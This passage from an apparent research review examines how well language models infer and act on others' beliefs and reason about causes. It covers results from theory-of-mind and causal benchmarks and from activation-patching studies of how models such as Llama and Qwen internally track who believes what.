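The genres cause another mismatch. If John likes only apples, he can take an apple from a container that holds both fruits, but Alex can't skip the romance in an action-romance film, so he might reasonably wait for a pure action film. The prompts in the earlier report also differ in wording. GPT-4o had to predict which container John "would" take fruit from, but had to say which screening Alex "should" go to, which sounds like advice. These differences weaken the evidence against abstractness, but they matter much less for consistency because the researchers tested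 that within each world.

The researchers' method overestimates the probability of words that GPT-4o splits into two tokens, such as "dislikes", which becomes "dis" and "likes". Muchovej and colleagues doubt that this matters, since it affects both worlds alike. The overestimate could still distort the strict test for desires, but it doesn't explain why predictions about boxes and films differ.

GPT-4o also had to answer immediately in a fixed format. Other models' errors on syllogisms nearly disappeared when they wrote out their reasoning, so GPT-4o might have been more consistent if allowed to do the same. The researchers tested only this one model, from 2024, though they expect others to do similarly. They had no human participants, so the study doesn't show how consistent people are on these questions.

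The method will stay useful longer than the result. The strict test needs token probabilities, so it could not be used on models such as Claude 3.5, but the lenient test can work with only final answers. Researchers could therefore use the lenient test on current reasoning models, preferably with new worlds in which the costs actually match.

### Choosing whom to help

A model that can infer a person's belief may still fail to use it when deciding what to do. *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) showed this by changing the question at the end of ToMi's Sally-Anne stories. In one story, Owen leaves a suit in a cupboard and Nathan moves it to a basket. The researchers added that both men plan to use the suit soon, then asked the model which person it would most want to help by providing information. The answer is Owen, because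 he thinks the suit is still in the cupboard.

In mid-2023, GPT-4 got 93% of the original belief questions right but chose the right person only 50% of the time. The larger version of PaLM 2 scored 87% on the belief questions but only 30% on choosing the right person, close to the 26% expected from guessing. People chose the right person about 90% of the time.

GPT-4 came close to human performance when told where Owen would look, and it also improved when told only that the information was about an object's location. Most of the difficulty was therefore in recognising that Owen's belief mattered. Telling GPT-4 to predict each character's future problems and then consider how to help raised its score to 71% without revealing anything about the story. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a model can know the relevant fact and still not use it.

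### Predicting what Mary will do

The same gap appears when a model only has to predict someone else's behaviour. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and accepted by all three human checkers. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model is then asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable.

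The strongest models, including GPT-5, were over 95% accurate at judging what Mary knows. Most did far worse at predicting what she would do, although o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was 84% accurate. The stories never use words such as "sees" or "believes", so a model gets no direct cue that the question depends on what Mary knows.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* looks more closely at Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. It was right 99.4% of the time about what characters knew but only 28.9% of the time about what they would do. The second score is below the 50% that guessing would give because the model usually predicted that people would act on facts they didn't know, for example that Mary would report mould she had never seen.

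A reminder of the character's mental state raised Llama's score on behaviour to 63.2%. When the prompt instead included related questions with their answers, the score rose to 66.0%, but accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Both questions depend on the same fact, that Mary doesn't know about the mould. If the examples had taught Llama to reason from that fact, both scores should have risen. Only one did, which suggests that Llama had learned something about one type of question.

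### Acting on a false belief in a conversation

In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) put false beliefs into simulated conversations. They used Concordia, a program in which language models play characters and another model works out the effects of their actions. In one scene, a character asks, "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If only the listener knows this, he should explain that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. If both know, and each knows that the other does, the speaker is probably asking whether the window can still be opened.

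The researchers ran 200 simulations, 40 for each of five arrangements of the characters' knowledge. In each, the model chose the listener's action from four options. The researchers refer to GPT-4, but they used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, in November 2024. Its accuracy was low throughout and did not improve when the prompt stated what each character believed about the other's beliefs, so the problem can't have been only a failure to infer those beliefs.

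The effects that GPT-4o-mini generated for the characters' actions often didn't fit the scene either. When the same model rated how well they fitted, the highest average was 2.11 out of 5. Two human experts checked the ratings.

This is fairly weak evidence against language models in general. It comes from one small model, and many scenes also involved sarcasm, threats or hints, which a model could misread even if it kept track of everyone's beliefs. Some expected answers are also debatable. When both characters know about the handle but neither knows that the other does, the expected answer is that the listener tells the speaker about it, though the speaker already knows. Without human answers to the same questions, it is hard to tell how many of the errors come from the scenes.

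### Giving Sally a false belief

Newer models did much better in a test that reverses the Sally-Anne task. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models deliberately create a given belief by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, Olivia must end up in the conference room believing that the laptop is in a desk drawer, while it is really in the filing cabinet. One solution is to put the laptop in the drawer while Olivia watches, send her to the conference room and then move the laptop to the filing cabinet, as Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away.

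Harder tasks combined up to three such goals or required beliefs about other people's beliefs. The researchers placed 120 sets of goals in each of five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, to make 600 tasks. Forty people each did 15 tasks using a drag-and-drop display. The models also answered questions about stories in which the same goals had already been achieved, and passed only if they got every question right.

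Of the 600 tasks, 440 involved a false belief. These are more informative because a model can often create true beliefs just by letting everybody watch. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, succeeded on about 88% of the true-belief tasks but only one of the 440 false-belief tasks.

| False-belief tasks | Passed the questions | Succeeded by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | not tested | 55% |
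| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of these models at answering the questions and the worst at acting. GPT-5 did about equally well at both and clearly outperformed people, although the human score may understate what people can do with more practice. These models are from 2025, and later ones may well do better.

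GPT-5's equal scores don't necessarily mean that it used the same knowledge to answer questions and to act. It succeeded by acting in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had passed, but also in 73% of those whose questions it had failed. If a single record of the characters' beliefs determined both results, GPT-5 should have succeeded much less often in the tasks whose questions it had failed. The comparison is imperfect because the questions were about a story somebody else had planned, whereas GPT-5 could choose its own, perhaps simpler, route to the goal when acting. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have made GPT-5 better at tasks that require acting.

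They also report that the models' success varied more between settings than people's, and suggest this may mean the models lack a single general ability. The evidence is weak for GPT-5, because its success on false-belief tasks typically varied by about 4 percentage points between settings, and chance could produce differences of that size with only 88 such tasks per setting.

### Why knowing and doing come apart

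*Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible reasons for the gap between knowing and doing. A model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may represent the belief without this affecting its choice of action. The hints in Zhou and colleagues' study and the reminders given to Llama favour the second explanation for those models, since both helped without further training. However, when a reminder states the belief, the model no longer has to infer it.

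Other recent results show the gap isn't limited to a few models. *DialToM* (2026) tested how well 14 models inferred mental states from conversations and how well they used such states to forecast what would happen next. The difference between the two was statistically significant for every model in all three types of conversation, though unusually small for Gemini 3 Pro. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), 16 models that handle images as well as text had to coordinate through nonverbal signals. Instructing them to reason about each other's beliefs at a particular level did not reliably change what they did. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents moving around simple grids and found that they often represented information about the situation more reliably than their behaviour reflected, which fits the third explanation.

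Models may also score lower on acting simply because acting is harder. In Slater and colleagues' tasks, a model could answer each question separately but had to achieve all the goals at once, and a later move could undo an earlier success. Planning doesn't seem to be the only difficulty, since every model did better on the parts of a goal that were only about where people and things were than on the parts about beliefs. But creating a belief usually takes more steps than moving a laptop. A fairer comparison would match the number of steps, for instance by asking a model to leave Olivia with a false belief in one task and to arrange several objects in a fixed order in another.

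## Whether models reason from causal structure

A planner trying to leave Olivia with a false belief has to work out what each move will cause. People also ask language models causal questions that don't depend on anyone's beliefs, such as whether a drug will help or why a machine stopped. A model could answer by recalling what texts say about such causes, or by working out what follows from the causes described in the question, as structured simulation requires.

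### Seeing, intervening and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first is about what we can infer from one fact about another (seeing), the second is about what would happen if we changed something (intervening), and the third is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different (imagining otherwise). Researchers call questions at the third level counterfactuals.

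*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) uses chocolate as an example. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79, probably because wealth raises both. In a simplified version, a country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and has a sweet tooth, and it has many laureates if it is rich and has good universities. Wealth, a sweet tooth and good universities each have a 50% chance, independently of one another.

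| Level | Question | Chance of many laureates |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | A country eats a lot of chocolate. Does it have many laureates? | 50% |
| Intervening | A government gives everyone chocolate. Will the country have many laureates? | 25% |
| Imagining otherwise | A country eats a lot of chocolate and has many laureates. Would it have many if it had eaten little? | 100% |

If we learn that a country eats a lot of chocolate, we can infer that it is rich, which raises the chance that it has many Nobel laureates from 25% to 50%. Handing out chocolate doesn't make a country rich, so the chance stays at 25%. A counterfactual question is whether a country with many laureates would still have them if it had eaten a different amount of chocolate. To answer it, we infer from the laureates that the country is rich and has good universities, change only the chocolate, and find that the laureates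 remain.

Pearl writes $\Pr(L\mid C)$ for the probability of laureates $L$ when we observe chocolate consumption $C$, and $\Pr(L\mid do(C))$ for the probability when we intervene to cause that consumption. Observations can't determine the effect of an intervention without some causal assumptions. For example, the chocolate data would also fit a world in which eating chocolate made people better scientists.

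### The "causal parrots" argument

Zečević and colleagues point out that, despite this limit, a model trained only on text can answer questions about interventions by learning correlations among statements about causes. A scientist can infer that altitude affects temperature by measuring temperatures at many heights, while a model can be trained on a Wikipedia sentence saying that temperature falls with altitude. The model processes that sentence like any other text, and can learn that the words of the question tend to appear with the words of the answer.

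Zečević and colleagues make this precise with a "meta" causal model. One causal model is meta to another if observing the first answers questions about interventions in the second. In the chocolate case, the meta model could be a diagram with arrows from wealth to chocolate consumption and from wealth to laureates. Anyone who sees the diagram can tell that handing out chocolate won't produce more laureates. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the relevant causal fact and repeating that fact was the best way to reduce the training error.

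The argument shows that a model can answer questions about familiar causes without being able to reason about causes, so right answers to such questions are weak evidence of that ability. The conjecture that models answer correctly only by repeating causal facts from their training data remains unproved. To prove it, researchers would have to trace those facts in the data and show that repeating them minimised the error. Zečević and colleagues, who tested only how well models answer, consider this infeasible or extremely difficult.

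Their title also states that language models "are not causal". One of their reasons is that a transformer's design includes no equations for causal mechanisms. This describes the architecture and leaves open what training might produce in it. A theorem by Richens and Everitt supports the opposite conclusion, but only for agents that already cope with many changes in their environment. Learning a fact from text also doesn't prevent anyone from reasoning with it. Most people have only read or heard that mountains are colder, but they can still work out that they need a coat for a mountain pass they have never visited.

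In one of their own experiments, a model used causes it could not have learned from its training text. The questions were about short causal chains of imaginary things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, and GPT-4 got all six. Six questions is a very small sample, and GPT-4 needed only the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. But that rule works for any content, so applying it differs from the recitation of causal facts that the conjecture describes.

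### Inferring causes from correlations

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions that test a harder skill. Each question lists the correlations among several variables, named only by letters, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows from them.

Suppose A and B are independent but each correlates with C, and that nothing outside the three variables matters. Then A and B must both cause C. Suppose instead that A and B correlate but become independent once we know C. Then A could cause B through C, B could cause A through C, or C could cause both, so it doesn't follow that A causes B.

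In 2023, language models scored close to chance on causal reasoning questions. According to *Brain in a Vat* (2023), further training on such questions helped only when the names and wording resembled the training examples. The models failed when researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions. Renaming a variable doesn't change the causal structure, so these failures are strong evidence that those models had learned patterns in the text.

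Models of that period may still have been able to carry out the reasoning. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) divided the Corr2Cause task into the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard method that removes links between independent variables and then works out the direction of the remaining links. They asked about one step at a time and included the earlier answers in each new prompt. This improved the scores of all five models they tested, and the results held up when the names and wording were changed. Part of the difficulty was therefore finding and following a method. Most people don't know that method either, so Corr2Cause scores are weak evidence of how well models reason about everyday causes.

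In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on CausalProbe-2024, a set of causal questions based on BBC and Guardian articles. The articles were published between January and April 2024, after the models' training data had been collected. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions for the two main versions, one easy and one hard. Claude 3 Opus scored 99% on COPA, an older set of questions about causes and effects, but 76% on the easy version and 69% on the hard one. GPT-3.5 fell from 95% to 73% and 67%. Chi and colleagues conclude that these models mostly retrieve causal knowledge from training and can't derive much that is new.

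Freshness probably isn't the whole explanation. Both versions came from the same articles, so the gap between them must have another cause, such as the misleading cause-and-effect pairs in the hard version. Three of the four models also did better on CausalNet, which Chi and colleagues describe as fresh, than on the older e-CARE. To isolate the effect of freshness, researchers would need equally difficult questions about events from before and after a model's training data ends.

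### Two causes of one effect

Questions with no single correct answer avoid some of these problems. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) asked more than 20 models to make the same 11 judgements that 48 students had made in an earlier experiment. Each judgement concerned two independent causes of one effect, in a story about sociology, the weather or the economy. The stories did not state how strong the causes were, so no particular number was correct, and the researchers checked whether the answers were consistent with one another.

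They compared the answers with a formula called the noisy-OR, which is easiest to write for the chance that the effect is absent:

$$\Pr(\text{no effect})=(1-s_1c_1)\,(1-s_2c_2)\,(1-b)$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are 1 if a cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the chances that each cause produces the effect when present, and $b$ is the chance that something unmentioned produces it. The effect is absent only if all of these fail to produce it, so the formula multiplies their chances of failing and subtracts the product from 1 to get the chance that the effect occurs.

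Take a lawn that rain or a sprinkler can make wet, with strengths of 0.8 and no background cause. The lawn gets wet 80% of the time with one cause and 96% of the time with both. Suppose that rain and the sprinkler each have a 50% chance beforehand, and that the lawn is wet. If the sprinkler was off, it must have rained, so the probability of rain is 1.00. If the sprinkler was on, the probability is only

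$$\frac{0.5\times0.96}{0.5\times0.96+0.5\times0.80}\approx0.55.$$

Once we know the sprinkler was on, the wet lawn gives us little reason to believe it rained. Statisticians call this inference explaining away. The story doesn't state the conclusion, so the solver has to reason back from the effect to its causes, as an observer does when inferring what Sally saw from where she walks.

In this example, the probability of rain is 0.45 lower when the sprinkler was on than when it was off. The students' judgements differed by only about 0.1, while most models showed a considerably larger difference. The students' weak explaining away, which Dettki and colleagues treat as a bias, may be partly reasonable. If both causes have a strength of 0.5 and background causes wet the lawn 40% of the time, the probability of rain is 0.64 when the sprinkler was off and 0.55 when it was on. The students seemed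 to allow more for unmentioned causes than most models did. They also made an error that is harder to defend and that most models avoided. Before they knew anything about the effect, learning about one cause changed their belief in the other, although the story described the causes as independent.

Dettki and colleagues then replaced the variables with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" and, in some versions, added irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern of answers hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers changed much more when it answered immediately, but were more stable when it reasoned in writing. For many models, irrelevant text weakened explaining away, and written reasoning largely reversed this effect. The students never saw these versions, so we can't compare people and models on them.

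These results are stronger evidence for the structured view than a high score on familiar stories would be. Because the names were random, the models could not have relied on recalling particular causes. The researchers also fitted the formula to ten of a model's judgements and used it to predict the eleventh, often quite accurately. That would be unlikely if each answer came from a separate association.

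But the structure is small, and textbooks often use it as an example. Gemini 2.5 Pro also assumed that the stated causes almost always produce their effect and that almost nothing else does. Under those assumptions, the main inference still uses the causal structure, but it is easy because it reduces to elimination (the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, so it rained).

### High scores on CLadder and chance scores on CounterBench

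*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, October 2026) seems to contradict this. The study examined CLadder, a program released by Jin and colleagues in 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions on all three of Pearl's levels and calculates the answers. The questions usually include a description of the causes and several probabilities. Scores have risen from 56% for GPT-3.5 to 95% for GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning.

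Clarke and colleagues think the newer models have probably trained on CLadder questions and learned patterns in how the program writes them. For example, a model can answer many questions about the effect of an intervention by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". To see how far such patterns go, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many simple decision trees. It scored 87% using surface features such as a question's length, the presence of certain phrases and a few of the numbers.

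Five frontier models were also tested on questions with information removed that the reasoning should need. Removing the background conditions and the description of the causal structure lowered their accuracy by at most 4.2 percentage points. When some or all of the probabilities were removed, their accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about 0% over repeated attempts.

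On CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, the commercial models, including the newest, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o at the two ends of that range. The random forest scored 79.1%.

| Questions | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of CLadder | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| CLadder: average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
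| CLadder: collider bias | 100% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| CLadder: counterfactuals without chance | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| CounterBench | 79.1% | 51.9% | 50.3% |

The results for individual question types fit the shortcut explanation less well than the overall scores do. On counterfactuals without chance, surface features did not help the classifier, yet GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94% right. Collider-bias questions should be the easiest to answer by shortcut. They ask whether one cause of an effect influences the other, and the correct answer is always that it does not, because the two causes are independent. Whether to answer yes or no therefore depends only on whether the question contains "not", and the numbers in the question never matter. A model that had learned this pattern from CLadder should score close to 100%, but GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning scored 58.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7%.

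The experiments with missing text can also be interpreted in more than one way. A model may be able to infer the causal structure from the probabilities that remain. When those are missing too, it can use background knowledge of the subject, because the story alone often predicts the answer in CLadder. The experiments still show that a model can answer correctly without doing the calculation the question calls for, but not that it skips the calculation when all the information is there.

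### What CounterBench measures

The near-chance scores on *CounterBench* look like the strongest evidence against the view that models reason from causal structure. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) builds its questions from templates filled with nonsense names. A simple question states that X causes V1, V1 causes V2 and so on up to Y, then asks, "Would Y occur if not X instead of X?" Exactly half of the 1,200 answers are "yes", so guessing would score about 50%.

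A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. GPT-4o mini did so on four of the five types of question when Chen and colleagues used a plain prompt. GPT-4o scored 52.8% with that prompt, and 52.2% when Clarke and colleagues used a prompt that asked for one word. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it reached 75.8% with instructions to set out the causal relationships and reason step by step, and 89.4% with CoIn, a detailed procedure with worked examples. GPT-4o can therefore answer such questions with better instructions.

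GPT-5.5's score of 50.3% with medium reasoning is harder to explain, since the model could reason before giving its one-word answer. The test's conventions may explain it. In everyday language, "X causes V1" leaves open whether V1 could happen without X, and "X and V1 together cause V2" leaves open whether either alone would be enough. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference answered 97.75% of a sample of 200 questions correctly, which suggests that the labels are sound for readers who know the conventions. But the students had received practice examples and guidelines and discussed the standards beforehand, preparation that the one-word prompt didn't give the models.

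CoIn's worked examples might have taught GPT-4o a shortcut instead of the conventions, and the random forest's score shows that CounterBench has shortcuts. However, GPT-4o beat the forest by ten points, and CoIn raised accuracy on CLadder's counterfactuals from 64% to 79%. A better test would state the conventions in one sentence, let GPT-5.5 reason, and count its "yes" and "no" answers separately. If the model still scored about 50%, there would be much stronger support for Clarke and colleagues' interpretation.

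The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Dettki and colleagues tested whether models' judgements about one small, clearly described structure were consistent with each other, and found that the better models of 2025 passed even with meaningless names. Clarke and colleagues showed that high scores on CLadder can't establish a general ability to reason about causes, because a classifier without that ability scores nearly as high. Together, the results suggest that recent models can often reason from a causal structure stated in the question, but that their answers still depend heavily on the wording and the amount of guidance in the prompt.

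### Correcting a model's causal reasoning

In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) use the term "rung collapse" for answering a question about intervening as if it were about observing. On 1,360 scenarios, they report rung collapse rates from 0.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 17.3% for GPT-3.5, with 3.7% for GPT-5.2. These rates are almost exactly the models' error rates, so they don't capture the case that most concerns Chang and Geng, in which a model reaches the right answer through a mere correlation.

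GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5% of its wrong answers when Chang and Geng gave it feedback only on the outcome, and 77.6% when they criticised its causal reasoning, for example by pointing out an overlooked common cause. The model could evidently use the right causal structure once someone drew attention to it. But the test covered only about 50 wrong answers, and the researchers used the answer key to find them.

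### Imagined interventions

A scientist who can't tell from correlations which of two causal structures is right can intervene and see what happens. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, built a method around this idea:

1. A language model proposes several causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects.
2. A program picks the intervention whose outcome would best tell these graphs apart.
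3. The language model answers whether one variable would change if someone set another.
4. The program raises the probability of the graphs that agree with the answer, then repeats the process.

If two graphs start out equally likely and each answer is right 90% of the time, one answer raises the probability of the graph it favours to 90%, and a second independent answer favouring the same graph raises it to 98.8%. On Corr2Cause, the method raised GLM-5.1's score from 34.2 to 93.2 out of 100 without further training, slightly above the 92.0 of a model trained on over 200,000 such questions.

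The model still answers from the same list of correlations, without intervening on any variable, so it gets no new information about them. The gain probably comes from splitting a hard question into smaller ones and combining the answers, as Sgouritsa and colleagues had done with the PC algorithm. Real interventions would require an environment that responds, such as the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, where players discover the rules by acting.

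Roy and Parbhoo also tested graphs with 7 to 24 variables. GLM-5.1 reached 83.2% accuracy with their method, compared with 52.2% for a smaller network trained on such questions. However, every causal claim in this test is false, so a program that always answers "no" would score 100%. The result shows that the method accepts fewer false claims, but not whether it recognises true ones.

They explain the failures of ordinary training with a theorem that certain predictors can't distinguish causal graphs with nearly identical statistics. Their main example compares a chain, in which A causes C and C causes B, with a fork, in which C causes both A and B. They state that the two require opposite answers, but the correct answer is the same for both, so a model doesn't need to tell them apart. The chain and the fork produce exactly the same pattern of correlations and independencies, and a claim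 in Corr2Cause counts as valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the pattern.

### Training on causal simulators

Some networks can learn all three steps of counterfactual reasoning from suitable examples. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small transformers on pairs of numbers related by $y=\beta x+u$, where $\beta$ is constant within a sequence and $u$ is a hidden influence on each pair. If $\beta$ is 2 and one pair is $x=3$, $y=7$, then $u$ must be 1, so $y$ would have been 11 if $x$ had been 5. The networks are not given $\beta$ or $u$, and must infer what they need from the other pairs. Their predictions were close to optimal on new sequences, and networks trained on more varied data did better.

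In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) applied a similar idea to a language model. They had GPT-5 write small computer programs that simulate causal systems, adding one variable at a time. Each program can calculate the result of any intervention, so the researchers could generate as many questions with correct answers as they wanted. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on its own correct solutions, starting with systems of two variables and ending with eight. The variables had meaningless four-letter names, so knowledge of real causes couldn't help.

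On new systems of up to ten variables, the model's accuracy rose from 14.7% to 39.2%, compared with 44.7% for GPT-5.5, a far larger model without this training. A guess would rarely be right because the model had to predict the value of every variable. Accuracy also improved on medical systems, descriptions in ordinary language, and causal problems written by other researchers. Training on programs helped more on ordinary-language tests than training on ordinary-language descriptions did. These gains are hard to attribute to the wording of the training questions.

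The improvement only partly carried over to programs about medicine, where training raised the model's score from 18.3% to 31.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 60.9%. All the untrained models did better on the medical programs than on the ones with meaningless names, but the trained model did worse. A difference in difficulty between the two sets can't explain this reversal, so part of what the model learned seems to be specific to programs with meaningless names.

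## What happens inside a model when it tracks a belief

If a language model tracks beliefs, its internal activity should contain information about who saw what, and changing that information should change the model's answer. Researchers can test this on open models because they can record and edit that activity while the model runs.

### Attention heads

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and its attention heads move information between tokens. Qwen2.5-14B, which several of the studies below use, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads in total.

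A head first determines which tokens to read from. It computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from the vector of each token so far, and gives the most weight to the tokens whose keys best match the query:

$$w_{t\to s}\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $q_t$ is the query at token $t$, $k_s$ is the key at token $s$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The head then copies information from those tokens, in proportion to the weights, and adds it to the current token's vector. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last token. If a story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", the information that David left the wine in the garage has to reach the final "the".

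### Reading information out and changing it

A probe like the one that found the board in Othello-GPT could show that a model's activity contains information about whether David saw Marta move the wine, but it couldn't show that the model uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe can also succeed by detecting something that tends to occur together with the property it is meant to detect.

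Two other studies show that this is a practical problem. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), switching off features of a model's activity that mattered to both a probe and the model's output changed the output much more often than switching off the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that a standard type of probe can read a quantity accurately from a network, while editing the activity along the probe's direction fails to change the output as it should.

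Activation patching tests directly whether the model uses the information. In a simple example from Steele, Wen and Han (2026), *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks. The researchers also run the model on a story in which the colour is red, then copy a small part of the activity from that run into the first, leaving the rest unchanged. The answer changes to "red", so the copied part must carry the colour that the model uses.

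The same study shows that a probe can be misleading. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe perfectly classified whether a colour word in the story described Anna's belief or the real cup. But when the researchers edited the part of the activity at that word that controls the answer, answers about Anna's belief and about the real cup changed almost equally. The model instead distinguished the two at the end of the question.

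According to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), patching results can depend on which two texts researchers compare, how much of the model's activity they copy and how they measure the effect.

### How a model finds what Bob believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used patching to work out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about beliefs. In one of their CausalToM stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Bob believes each container holds, the model should answer "beer" for the bottle and "unknown" for the cup, because the instructions require "unknown" when a character has no belief.

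The researchers found that the model relies on a pattern they call a lookback. It places one copy of a marker next to a piece of information and another copy at the later token that will need the information. An attention head can then match the two copies and fetch it. In Llama's 80 layers, this works as follows:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all first (layers 20–34).
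2. The token "beer" receives copies of the markers for Bob and the bottle, next to its own marker. This binds the three together (layers 33–38). The same happens with Carla, the cup and the coffee.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, and copies of their markers move to the last token. Attention heads match them with the pair stored at "beer" and bring back the marker "first drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention heads use this marker to find the first drink in the story and fetch the word "beer".

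The best evidence for the last step comes from an experiment with two stories. The question about the original story concerned Carla's cup, and the right answer was "coffee". In the second story, Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the model's run on the second story into its run on the original, one layer at a time.

| Where they copied the vector | Model's answer |
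|---|---|
| Nowhere | Coffee |
| A layer between 34 and 52 | Beer |
| A layer after 56 | Tea |

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories. The first drink is tea in the second story but beer in the original, so the answer makes sense only if the middle layers carry the marker "first drink" and not yet the drink's name. It is hard to see how a model that had memorised typical endings would give this answer.

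In another check, the researchers swapped the markers for characters and containers in the story. The model's answer stayed the same, because both copies of each marker changed and still matched. When the researchers swapped the markers but kept the drinks' vectors fixed, the copies no longer matched as before and the model named the other drink.

### When one character can see another

Some of the stories also state that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he should now believe that the cup contains coffee. At this sentence, the model forms another marker, this one for the relation between the two characters. At later tokens, the model uses this marker to retrieve information about Carla and adds that information to what it attributes to Bob.

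To trace this, Prakash and colleagues copied activity from a story in which one character can observe the other into a story in which she can't. Up to layer 23, copying the activity at the sentence about observing was enough to change the model's answer. After layer 31, copying the activity at the question was enough. Between those layers, the answer changed only when they copied both, as expected if two copies of a marker have to match. The researchers think the fetched information is the marker for the observed character, but they can't confirm this with stories that have only two characters.

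The mechanism also appeared in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The evidence from other stories is weaker. On BigToM, the test set that includes Noor and the swapped milk, Llama-3-70B went through similar steps at similar layers, but different parts of its activity carried the markers. It may have learned similar procedures separately for different kinds of text. With three characters and three containers, all three models succeeded when no character could see another, but none succeeded reliably when some characters could see others.

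The researchers also analysed only three of 15 models, those that scored above 80% on both kinds of story, and used only stories that the model answered correctly. Characters in CausalToM never move or swap anything, so they can lack a belief but cannot hold a false one. Models may not match on order alone. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes two alternatives, one of which uses the name in the question to find the item.

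### When a model retrieves the wrong belief

*Beyond Belief Nesting* examines both errors and successes in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, and includes patching and related experiments. It uses questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" On questions with four nested beliefs, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's would have been correct for a shorter version of the question, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?"

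The researchers then stopped the models from reading particular paragraphs of the story. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question made its answer more than 100,000 times less likely. When it had instead answered a shorter question, the paragraph that settled that question usually mattered most (in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen). In those cases, the models used evidence from the story but retrieved it for the wrong chain of beliefs.

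### Detecting that a belief is out of date

Sahin and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct handles stories about false beliefs. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and then Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the matching version, she sees him move it. Two other stories involve dyed hair and a library book.

Each story also has a version without beliefs, in which a photographer takes a picture before or after the change. A third version uses a few lines of Python. After `b = a.copy()`, the list `b` keeps its old values when `a` changes, like an outdated belief. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

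The researchers compared prompts that differed in the correct answer, in whether the belief, photograph or variable was out of date, or in both. They patched one attention head at a time and measured how much this changed the model's answer. Heads in layers 29–35 signalled whether the belief no longer matched the world, and a largely separate group in layers 36–46 retrieved the answer.

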